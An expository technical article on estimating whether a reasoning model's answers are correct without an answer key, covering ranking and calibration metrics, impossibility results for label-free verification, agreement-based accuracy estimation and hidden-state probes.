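# Judging a reasoning model's answers without ground-truth labels

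## Scoring an answer when no answer key is available

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it gives a final answer. Examples include OpenAI's recent GPT models and openly released models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. These models solve hard problems in mathematics, programming and science, but they also make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually reads much like a right one. Errors are easy to count on a benchmark, which comes with an answer key, but a person who asks the model a new question has no key to check against. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to give each answer a correctness score, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be right and which a program can compute from the model's own outputs and internal states.

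### What a reasoning model produces

The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In open models, a special marker ends the reasoning, and the final answer follows. The reasoning can take from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*.

Before writing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole text. This product is tiny for any long text, good or bad, so researchers often correct for length (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

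The probabilities come out at the end of a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector for every token and outputs a new one, and these vectors are the model's hidden states. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a fairly small model that Bi, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested in *CoT-Kinetics*, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector, so a trace of 10,000 tokens involves about a billion numbers. Bi and colleagues average the vectors over the tokens of the trace, which leaves one vector per layer, or about 100,000 numbers in all.

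White-box methods need hidden states or token probabilities, so they are mostly useful to people who run open models on their own machines and to the developers of closed models. OpenAI, for example, shows customers only a summary of its models' raw reasoning and does not share the models' hidden states.

### Why users need to know which answers are wrong

The most obvious use of a confidence score is to decide which answers a human should check. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports an error rate of 7.3% on 1,218 test prompts. Among the 80% of answers in which the model had most confidence, the error rate was 2.6%. A reviewer who read only the other 243 answers would have caught 64 of the 89 errors. The most confident 35% of answers contained no errors.

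Sending an answer to a human in this way is deferral. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes a model built for such decisions, distinguishes deferral from abstention. The user imposes deferral afterwards, with a threshold that suits the application, whereas a model learns in training to abstain by choosing "I don't know".

A correctness score can also be used to pick the best of several answers to the same question, or to save computation. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, try to predict which traces are likely to succeed, so that the model doesn't have to finish the others. *CoRE* (2025) describes a way to stop the model early when its reasoning starts repeating itself. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, so shorter reasoning also costs less.

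For all of these purposes, the worst case is a confident error, a wrong answer that the model gives high probability or repeats consistently. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, call this the most dangerous kind of failure. A confident error is accepted without review because only hesitant answers are flagged.

In some fields, a user can check the answer directly instead of relying on a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean can verify a derivation, along with code that has unit tests, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games. Even in these fields, checking is less reliable than it sounds. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that the reliability of widely used answer checkers for mathematics varied by 41 points, mostly because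 of how they handled blank spaces.

Medicine, law and finance mostly lack such checkers. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) point out that without a trustworthy confidence score, somebody has to review every output by hand, which removes much of the benefit of automation, and that long reasoning traces slow each review. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes the same problem in healthcare and in business software that calls other tools, where checking requires expensive human review or an elaborate system of model judges.

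Researchers need an answer key to test a correctness score, so they test mostly on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where users need the score least.

### The task in formal terms

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, a paper that proposes a score based on hidden states, give the usual statement of the problem. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the question, $y$ for the true answer and $\hat{y} = f(x)$ for the model's answer. The score is

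$$s = S(x, \hat{y}, f)$$

and the rule is to accept the answer if $s > \gamma$, for some threshold $\gamma$, and otherwise to reject it. The function $S$ may use the question, the answer and anything inside the model. It may not use $y$, an external tool or a supervised trainer, meaning a component that has learned from answers marked right or wrong.

Wang and colleagues' definition of self-evaluation is narrower than "label-free" because it bans external tools. Asking the same model a question twenty times would count as self-evaluation. Gorbett and Jana's method would not, even though it needs no ground-truth labels, because a second model reads the first one's answer.

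The threshold $\gamma$ is a more serious problem because finding its best value directly requires labels, even though computing $s$ does not. Wang and colleagues describe the core goal as finding the threshold that gives the best classification accuracy, and accuracy is agreement with the labels $y$.

Bi and colleagues present their score as a measure of how sound a model's reasoning is, and they stress that flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. But their experiments compare the score with the correctness of the final answer, so the results don't show how well it measures reasoning.

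### Ranking, probability and decision

People ask a correctness score to do three different jobs, and a score can be good at one and poor at another.

Ranking means scoring right answers above wrong ones, in any units. It is enough for a reviewer who has time to read only the 200 least certain answers, or for a program that keeps the best of eight candidates.

Giving a calibrated probability is more demanding than ranking answers. About 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 should be right. A hospital that will tolerate one error in a hundred needs calibrated probabilities, since it cannot learn from a ranking alone how many of the top answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one flags its mistakes.

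Accepting or rejecting an answer requires a threshold for its score. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score tracks correctness, usually lowers selective risk too.

A confidence score can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that a probe, a small classifier on hidden states, may separate right from wrong well while its probabilities are badly off. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' benchmark of six reasoning models, the models' stated confidence and a probe on segments of the trace ranked answers almost equally well, with AUROC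 of 0.603 and 0.598, but the probe's average calibration error was lower, at 0.197 versus 0.279.

### The metrics, with an example

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends only on the order of the scores. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, recall is the share of right answers that are accepted, and AUPR averages precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. FPR@95 is the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the right ones, so lower is better.

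For calibration the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.3, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in four of them, because 0.9 is above both wrong scores, while 0.7 and 0.4 are each above only 0.3. AUROC is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67. Accepting at least 95% of three right answers means accepting all three, so the threshold must be just below 0.4. At that threshold, the wrong answer at 0.8 is accepted and the one at 0.3 is rejected, so FPR@95 is 0.5.

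Squaring every score gives 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16 for the right answers and 0.64 and 0.09 for the wrong ones, so the order does not change.

| | Original scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AUPR (mean precision at each right answer) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| FPR@95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean confidence (accuracy is 0.60) | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| ECE, all answers in one group | 0.02 | 0.16 |
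| ECE, two groups divided at 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Selective risk at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the ranking metrics the same but changes calibration and the effect of a fixed threshold. AUROC, a ranking metric, therefore suits scores that aren't probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because a model's stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values.

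Each metric can mislead. ECE depends on the grouping, as the table shows, and it cannot detect a score that carries no information. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the degenerate case in which ECE is zero and AUROC is 0.5. Failures in opposite directions can also cancel out when ECE averages them. In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models choose between two of their own solutions and state a confidence. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the best ECE, 0.199. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a worse ECE, 0.260, but scored about eleven times higher on a stricter measure requiring good accuracy and close calibration within each category of question.

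AUPR rises with the share of right answers, so a high value may mean only that the questions were easy. Bi and colleagues included a random score in their comparisons. For a 14-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the random score had an AUROC of 0.49 and an AUPR of 0.932. The model's own maximum token probability ranked answers better but had a slightly lower AUPR of 0.931.

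FPR@95 can depend on very few cases. With a 32-billion-parameter model on the same problems, Bi and colleagues' score reached an AUROC of 0.64, but at the threshold that keeps 95% of the right answers, it also accepted 96% of the wrong ones, compared with 94% for the random score. The model got roughly 94% of the 1,319 problems right, so these percentages are based on about 80 wrong answers, and a two-point difference means little. Still, a user who wanted to keep nearly all the right answers would have gained nothing from the score.

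Researchers normally compute AUROC over answers to many different questions, so a score can do well merely by detecting hard questions. Such a score helps a reviewer but can't help a program choose among eight answers to one question, because the difficulty is the same for all eight.

### Where labels enter a method

*The Geometry of Reasoning*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes GeoR, a score based on how hidden states change across layers. Its abstract states the complaint behind much of the recent work: "Existing methods often rely on ground-truth labels or shallow output probabilities." The probabilities are "shallow" because they reflect only the end of the computation, not what happened in earlier layers.

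The criticisms of trained classifiers and of output probabilities both have some merit. *Circe* (2026) tested two classifiers that other researchers had trained on labelled data, applying them to a model's own answers on four benchmarks. Their AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.58, close to guessing. Three label-free methods, including *Circe*'s own, did better, but the threshold it reports all three exceeding on every benchmark is only 0.55. The case against output probabilities looks weaker. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' benchmark, a classifier given only statistics of token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.639, compared with 0.653 for a similar one given hidden states.

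"Rely on labels" is also too vague to be much use, because labels can enter at five stages:

1. Training. A classifier learns from answers marked right or wrong.
2. The score's direction and settings. Somebody has to decide whether a larger value means "right" or "wrong", which layers to read and how to weight the parts.
3. The threshold. Somebody has to decide where acceptance begins.
4. The choice among methods. A user picks the one that did best on labelled data.
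5. Final evaluation. Researchers compare the scores with an answer key.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues use labels at every stage. They train on answers to 10,000 questions, hold back a fifth of this data to tune each method's settings in up to 100 trials, and screen out weak candidates using the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. They then rank the methods on some 52,000 further questions. A reader who adopts the top-ranked method is therefore also relying on those test labels to choose it.

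Methods described as label-free usually have no training stage, but they can still depend on labels, most easily in the choice of whether a high score indicates a right or wrong answer. Wang and colleagues sorted one model's answers into right and wrong on four datasets and compared the hidden states. They used the differences to set the sign of each part of their score, then included all four datasets in the final evaluation. The sign matters because reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.75 into 0.25. One version of their score reached 0.76 on mathematics with the model they had inspected, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but only 0.38 with its predecessor, Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct. Reversing the score would have worked better on the older model, but a user would have needed labels to know that.

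A method's settings may also depend on labels. Bi and colleagues' score includes a weight that someone must choose, and they compare three ways of averaging hidden states by their results on labelled answers. If that comparison guided the design, labels helped to build the method even though no classifier was trained on them.

Thresholds tend to be overlooked because AUROC and AUPR do not require one. FPR@95 does, but setting that threshold requires knowing which answers are right, so a user without labels could not find it. The headline results from Wang and colleagues, Bi and colleagues and the GeoR abstract all use these three metrics, which measure ranking and do not test calibration.

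All of this work uses labels for the final evaluation, and those labels may be unreliable. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had GPT-5-nano grade the open-ended answers. Woo and colleagues used three models as judges, which all agreed in only 53 to 75% of cases. *The Verification Tax* (2026) offers a proof that unlabelled outputs alone cannot determine a model's calibration error, which suggests that a model's estimate of its own reliability cannot replace evaluation with labels.

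## Why unlabelled data alone cannot establish correctness

In the last section's worked example, three of five answers were right, and the scores had an AUROC of 0.67. If the answer key were reversed, so that those three answers were wrong and the other two right, accuracy would be 40% instead of 60%, and AUROC would be 0.33. The questions, answers, probabilities and hidden states would not change, so a program that uses only those inputs would return the same estimate under either key. Any accuracy it reports would be off by at least 10 percentage points under one of the keys.

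The argument applies to any quantity that depends on the answer key. Here $Z$ is all the information available to a label-free estimator, and $Q$ is the quantity it estimates, such as accuracy, AUROC or calibration error.

1. Choose two answer keys, or "worlds", that are both compatible with $Z$ and that give different values, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$.
2. Since $Z$ is the same in both worlds, the estimator returns the same value $V$ in both.
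3. By the triangle inequality, $|V - Q_0| + |V - Q_1| \geq |Q_0 - Q_1|$.
4. So in at least one world the error is at least $|Q_0 - Q_1|/2$.

More unlabelled data doesn't help, because one can write two answer keys for a million questions as easily as for five. The argument doesn't determine how good a score is. The score is moderately useful in the first world above, but the user cannot tell from $Z$ which world they are in. The hidden-state score of Wang and colleagues is a real example, since it worked on one model but ranked answers backwards on its predecessor.

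Mathematics has only one answer key, so a program that can multiply needs no label to reject 57 as the answer to seven times eight. But such a program uses more than $Z$. It contains knowledge that connects questions to right answers, and this knowledge rules out most of the candidate worlds. Proof assistants and unit tests can also judge answers without labels because they add knowledge beyond $Z$. The argument still applies to whatever the available knowledge leaves undecided, which may be nearly everything for a hard question in medicine or law.

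### The theorem for calibration error

*The Verification Tax* applies the argument to calibration. Let $\eta(p)$ be the share of right answers among those with confidence $p$. The calibration gap is $\Delta(p) = \eta(p) - p$, and the calibration error is the average size of this gap. The paper assumes that the gap changes gradually, at a rate of at most $L$:

$$|\Delta(p_1) - \Delta(p_2)| \leq L\,|p_1 - p_2|$$

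If $L = 1$, for example, the gap at a confidence of 0.8 and the gap at 0.9 can differ by at most 0.1. Theorem 7 then gives a lower bound for every estimator $V$ that uses no ground-truth labels:

$$\sup_{\Delta}\, \mathbb{E}\,|V - \text{ECE}(\Delta)| \;\geq\; \frac{\min(L, 1)}{2}$$

Because of the supremum, the bound applies to the least favourable gap that $L$ allows. For $L \geq 1$ the bound is 0.5. Calibration error lies between 0 and 1, so a constant guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. No label-free estimator can therefore have a smaller worst-case error than that constant guess.

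The proof compares a world with no gap to a world with a constant gap of $\min(L,1)$. As written, it has a flaw. If $L \geq 1$, the second world has accuracy exceeding confidence by 1, so answers with a confidence of 0.9 would have to be right 190% of the time. The flaw is easy to repair by taking, as the second world, one in which every answer is wrong. The gap is then $-p$, which $L = 1$ allows, and the calibration error equals the model's mean confidence. The bound becomes half the mean confidence. For Llama-3.1-405B, which had a mean confidence of 0.96 on the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of the MMLU benchmark, that comes to 0.48, so the repair costs very little. (For a model with low confidence, a world in which every answer is right does the same job, and the bound never falls below 0.25.)

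### Whether access to the model's internals helps

Theorem 11 of *The Verification Tax* limits how far access to a model can replace labels when an auditor has some. The auditor knows the weights, the architecture and the training data, and has $m$ freshly labelled answers. If the model's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the auditor's worst-case error is still at least $c\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$ for some constant $c$. This bound shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. Access does help if it narrows the possible gaps to a family with few parameters. For example, if the only thing wrong with a model's confidence is a single scaling factor, the labels are needed to fix just one number.

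The paper's appendix extends the theorem to any side information that is independent of the fresh labels once the confidence scores are known. In white-box methods, a hidden-state score is useful precisely when, among answers with the same confidence, it tends to be higher for the correct ones. Such a score doesn't meet the independence condition, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

It is hard to find a feature in a model's hidden states that tracks truth without using labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) examined contrast-consistent search, which looks for a feature that behaves as truth should, in that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. They proved that arbitrary features can also meet this condition. In their experiments, unsupervised methods tended to find the most prominent feature, whether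 or not it was related to what the model knew. As with the two answer keys in the two-worlds problem, we cannot tell which feature is the right one from consistency alone.

### Where the paper claims too much

A worst-case bound has to cover cases that nobody expects in practice, including one where every answer is wrong. Llama-3.1-405B was far from that case on MMLU, where it got 84% of the questions right and had a measured calibration error of 0.118. Across three models on MMLU, *The Verification Tax* reports rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.95 between confidence and accuracy. Confidence therefore carried information about which answers were right, even though it could not be used on its own to verify that it was calibrated.

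The paper also reports that confidence did not predict the size of the calibration gap, and presents this as support for the theorem, but this evidence is weak. One of the MMLU correlations is −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three groups of answers would give. With so few points, almost any relationship would fail to reach significance.

Three corollaries are stronger than the proof supports. Corollary 8 applies the bound to a language model J that judges another model's answers, "regardless of J's capability". This holds only without any assumptions about the judge. If a judge's verdicts match the truth on at least 95% of the answers, the share of answers it marks as right is within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy, and a calibration error computed from its verdicts is within 0.05 of the true one, rather than within 0.5. A capable judge therefore helps a great deal, but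 unlabelled data cannot establish that its verdicts are at least 95% accurate.

Corollary 9 concludes that "Self-reported hallucination rates have zero information-theoretic content," where hallucination means fluent but false output. The proof shows only that two particular worlds look alike. Proving zero information would require showing that a model's outputs are unrelated to its correctness across all plausible worlds, and the paper's own correlations suggest that they are related.

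Corollary 10 is false as stated. According to the corollary, for every $\delta$, a label-free estimator must err by at least $\delta/2$ on some gap whose calibration error is exactly $\delta$. But an estimator that always returns $\delta$ makes no error on any such gap. The proof supports only the weaker claim that the estimator errs either on such a gap or on a perfectly calibrated model.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) model the truth as an unknown set of statements $K$ from a list of candidate sets. A detector receives true statements one by one, can query which statements the language model produces, and must eventually settle on whether the language model hallucinates, meaning that it produces any statement outside $K$. They prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could identify $K$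 itself, which it cannot do for most lists.

Suppose the candidates for the set of true statements are "all whole numbers" and, for each $n$, "the numbers up to $n$", and the language model produces every whole number. A detector given only true examples up to 100 cannot determine whether 101 is false or just hasn't appeared yet. If it is also given false statements labelled as false, it will eventually receive the first number outside the set, if there is one. Karbasi and colleagues prove that such labelled examples make detection possible for every countable list of candidates. But their detector has unlimited time, and it decides only whether the model ever hallucinates, not whether a given answer is wrong.

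### What an assumption buys

With a suitable assumption, unlabelled data can be used to calculate accuracy exactly. Suppose three judges each mark many answers as right (+1) or wrong (−1). Judge $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$, whether the answer is right or wrong. The judges' errors are independent given the truth, so an error by one judge on an answer doesn't make an error by another more likely.

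Write $T$ for the truth, coded in the same way, and $C_i$ for +1 if judge $i$ is correct and −1 if not. Then the judge's vote is $V_i = T C_i$. Multiplying the votes of two judges removes the unknown truth, because $T^2 = 1$:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_i V_j] = \mathbb{E}[C_i C_j] = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

The left side is the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, which anyone can compute without labels. Suppose it is 0.48 for judges 1 and 2, 0.36 for judges 1 and 3, and 0.48 for judges 2 and 3. With $r_i = 2p_i - 1$, the equations are

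$$r_1 r_2 = 0.48, \qquad r_1 r_3 = 0.36, \qquad r_2 r_3 = 0.48$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $r_1^2 = 0.36$, so $r_1 = 0.6$. Then $r_2 = 0.8$ and $r_3 = 0.6$, so the judges' accuracies are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8.

Two judges would not have been enough, because they give only one equation, $r_1 r_2 = 0.48$, which fits accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 but also 0.75 and 0.98.

Even with three judges, there is a second solution, $r = (-0.6, -0.8, -0.6)$, which corresponds to accuracies of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Judges with these accuracies would agree with one another exactly as often as judges with accuracies of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. Choosing between the solutions requires assuming that the judges do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for most judges on most questions, but it may fail on questions that are designed to mislead or that have a popular misconception as their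 natural answer.

The independence assumption causes more trouble. In each row below, all three judges are right 75% of the time:

| How the judges err | Agreement minus disagreement, each pair | Accuracy according to the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.25 | 75% |
| Never on the easy half of the questions, at random on the hard half | 0.50 | 85% |
| Always together, as copies of one judge | 1.00 | 100% |

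In the second row, the judges don't influence one another, but some questions are harder than others. The difference in difficulty alone makes the judges' errors coincide and inflates the estimate by 10 points.

### Accuracy from agreement, 1979 to 2017

The idea is much older than language models. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when the patient's true response is not available. The algorithm uses the current error rates to calculate the probability that each possible response is the true one, then uses those probabilities to revise the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. It can handle more than two categories, and people who recognise some categories better than others.

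*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) solved the three-judge equations in terms of agreement rates and tested the method on classifiers that decide whether a noun phrase names a particular kind of thing, such as a river or a beverage. With three classifiers and the independence assumption, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. The classifiers relied on different evidence, such as the adjectives or verbs that occur with a phrase, and their designers had tried to keep their errors independent, but the errors were still dependent. The gap between how often two classifiers erred together and the product of their separate error rates was on average about eight times that product.

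To address this, they dropped strict independence and chose, among all the error rates that fit the observed agreements, those with the least dependence. Some such choice is unavoidable because four classifiers give 11 agreement equations with 15 unknown error rates, so infinitely many solutions fit. With four classifiers, the average error on the noun phrases fell to 0.5 points. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, it was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. The method works when errors are close to independent, but the agreements alone are not enough to tell whether they are.

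Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, gave fast algorithms for estimating the accuracies of any number of binary classifiers. The algorithms rely on the same product structure, in which each off-diagonal entry in the table of covariances between classifiers is the product of one number for its row and one for its column.

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended the approach from counts of errors to graded losses, which penalise confident mistakes more heavily. Without assumptions, the relation between inputs and right answers could be anything, so unlabelled data cannot establish a model's error. They therefore assume that the input divides into three parts, or views, that are independent given the true label. This lets them estimate how each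 view responds to each label, but not which label is which. If somebody swapped the definitions of the digits 0 and 1 after training, no amount of unlabelled data would reveal it. Steinhardt and Liang therefore compute the error under the most favourable naming of the labels, which they call the "optimistic risk". It equals the true risk only if the model is at least roughly aligned with the right labels, which is the counterpart of assuming that judges beat chance.

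A later paper with the same main title, by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), uses a different kind of assumption, logical constraints such as mutual exclusion. If one classifier calls something a fish and another calls it a city, at least one of them is wrong. The same reasoning applies to a model that answers each question twice. If each question has only one right answer and the two answers differ on 30% of the questions, then at least 15% of all the answers are wrong, so we know without labels that accuracy is at most 85%. But agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy, because the model could be wrong every time its two answers agree.

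### Labels from one setting, answers from another

Users often have some labels, but for different questions from the ones they care about. A hospital might test a model on a public benchmark and then use it on its own cases. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that labelled data from one setting and unlabelled data from another can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the second setting only if the assumptions about what has changed also determine the relation between inputs and labels there. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

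A simplified version of their example shows why. A medical test is positive for 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy ones. In the town where doctors validated it, half the people tested are ill, so 60% of tests are positive and 80% of results are correct. In a second town, 78% of tests are positive. There are two natural explanations:

- A given result means what it did before, and more people happen to test positive. Accuracy then falls to 78%.
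- Illness is more common, at 80% of those tested, and the test responds to ill and healthy people as before. Accuracy then rises to 86%.

The labelled data from the first town and the unlabelled data from the second are identical under both explanations, but the test has become better under one and worse under the other.

Garg and colleagues propose a practical method called Average Thresholded Confidence. If a model is right on 80% of the labelled examples, the method finds the confidence threshold that 80% of them exceed. If only 70% of the new examples exceed that threshold, it predicts an accuracy of 70%. On a range of image and text classification tasks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail under some kinds of change in the data, and it still needs labels to set the threshold.

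### Bounds in place of exact estimates

The three-judge equations are poorly suited to language models because the models share errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes these shared errors to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests for dependence that remains after accounting for difficulty. Three answers sampled from a single model have even more in common.

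In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study what the votes of a panel of language models can reveal about the share of items whose true label is positive, when the models' errors may depend on one another in any way. If the items are a reasoning model's answers and "positive" means right, that share is the reasoning model's accuracy. Without further assumptions, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the votes might have the same distribution for right and wrong answers. Assuming that right answers receive at least as many favourable votes as wrong ones doesn't help, because the two distributions could still be the same. Any procedure that always returns an interval, and whose interval contains the true accuracy 95% of the time whatever that accuracy is, must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

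Outside information about the judges narrows the range. Let $\bar{w}$ be the share of answers that a judge accepts. If the judge accepts at least a share $a$ of the right answers and rejects at least a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the accuracy $\theta$ satisfies

$$\frac{\bar{w} + b - 1}{b} \;\leq\; \theta \;\leq\; \frac{\bar{w}}{a}$$

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. For a judge that accepts 70% of the answers, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, accuracy lies between 62.5% and about 78%. This requires no independence. The bounds can also combine several judges, and it then pays to record who voted for what. When Chen and colleagues had three models label toxic text, keeping track of each model's votes roughly halved the width of the range compared with a simple count.

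The range is wide, but the votes do not support a narrower one. The range also depends entirely on $a$ and $b$, which have to be measured by testing the judge on answers whose correctness is already known.

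## Classifiers trained on answers marked right or wrong

Since a user needs some labels anyway, an obvious approach is to collect many and train a classifier on the model's hidden states. The trained classifier can then score a new answer without knowing the correct one. This works as long as right and wrong answers differ in the same way on new questions as on the training questions.

### The standard recipe

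A reasoning model often reaches an answer, questions it and tries again, so one trace may contain several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, train a probe to judge each of them:

1. Split the trace into paragraphs, and start a new chunk wherever a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively" signals a change of course.
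2. Give the chunks and the correct answer to another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which finds the intermediate answer in each chunk and marks it right or wrong. Merge any chunk that has no answer into a neighbour that has one.
3. Take the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token. Call this vector $e$.
4. Train a small network to turn $e$ into a probability $p$ that the intermediate answer is right.

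The network computes

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\bigr)$$

where training sets the weights $W_1, b_1, W_2, b_2$, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues tried many settings and kept the smallest of the ten best networks. In 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, this network had no middle layer at all, so a weighted sum of the numbers in $e$ was enough.

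They trained on at most 1,000 questions from each of four datasets: GSM8K, MATH and AIME (competition problems harder than GSM8K's), and KnowLogic (logic puzzles). The table shows AUROC, with ECE in brackets, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
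| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

A probe trained on AIME itself had an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.10. Probes trained on other datasets are poorly calibrated on AIME, even when they rank answers well. For this model, probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH, but not from mathematics to logic. With another model, QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K.

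A change in the share of right answers is enough to cause this. In the training data, 71% of the model's intermediate answers on GSM8K were right, compared with 35% on AIME. Suppose that a certain hidden state is three times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. On GSM8K, the odds that an answer with that hidden state is right are 3 × 71/29, or about 7.3 to 1, a probability of 88%. On AIME, they are 3 × 35/65, or about 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. A probe that had learned the GSM8K figure would output 88% on both datasets, though it would still rank the answers correctly.

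Accuracy is also a misleading measure when the shares of right and wrong answers are unequal. The AIME probe for this model classified 85% of the test answers correctly, but its precision and recall imply that only about 12% of those answers were right. Rejecting every answer would therefore have been 88% accurate. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe had an excellent ECE of 0.03 even though it accepted nearly all the wrong answers along with 99% of the right ones.

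Zhang and colleagues also report that a probe on the hidden states can predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. About 70% of the test answers were right, so accepting every answer would have been more accurate than the earliest prediction and about as accurate as the halfway one. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of right answers, also rose towards the end of the chunk.

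The most practical result is on early stopping, where the program checks each intermediate answer as the model produces it and stops when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 88.6% of the problems right when left to finish. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy was the same and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer and accuracy was 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens. Finding a safe threshold for different questions would take some labels. Other methods try to stop early without labels.

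### Averages of past successes and failures

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained network with two averages. For each trace, it subtracts the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end, in every layer. It averages this change over 10,000 right solutions and, separately, over 10,000 wrong ones. It then accepts a new trace if the trace's change is closer to the average for right solutions than to the average for wrong ones, with distances averaged over the layers.

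Liang and colleagues call the method "training-free" because no step-by-step optimisation takes place. It nevertheless depends on 20,000 labels, and it is closely related to a probe. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the averages for right and wrong solutions in a single layer, $m$ the point halfway between them, and $h$ the change for a new trace. Then

$$\|h - \mu_0\|^2 - \|h - \mu_1\|^2 = 2\,(h - m)\cdot(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

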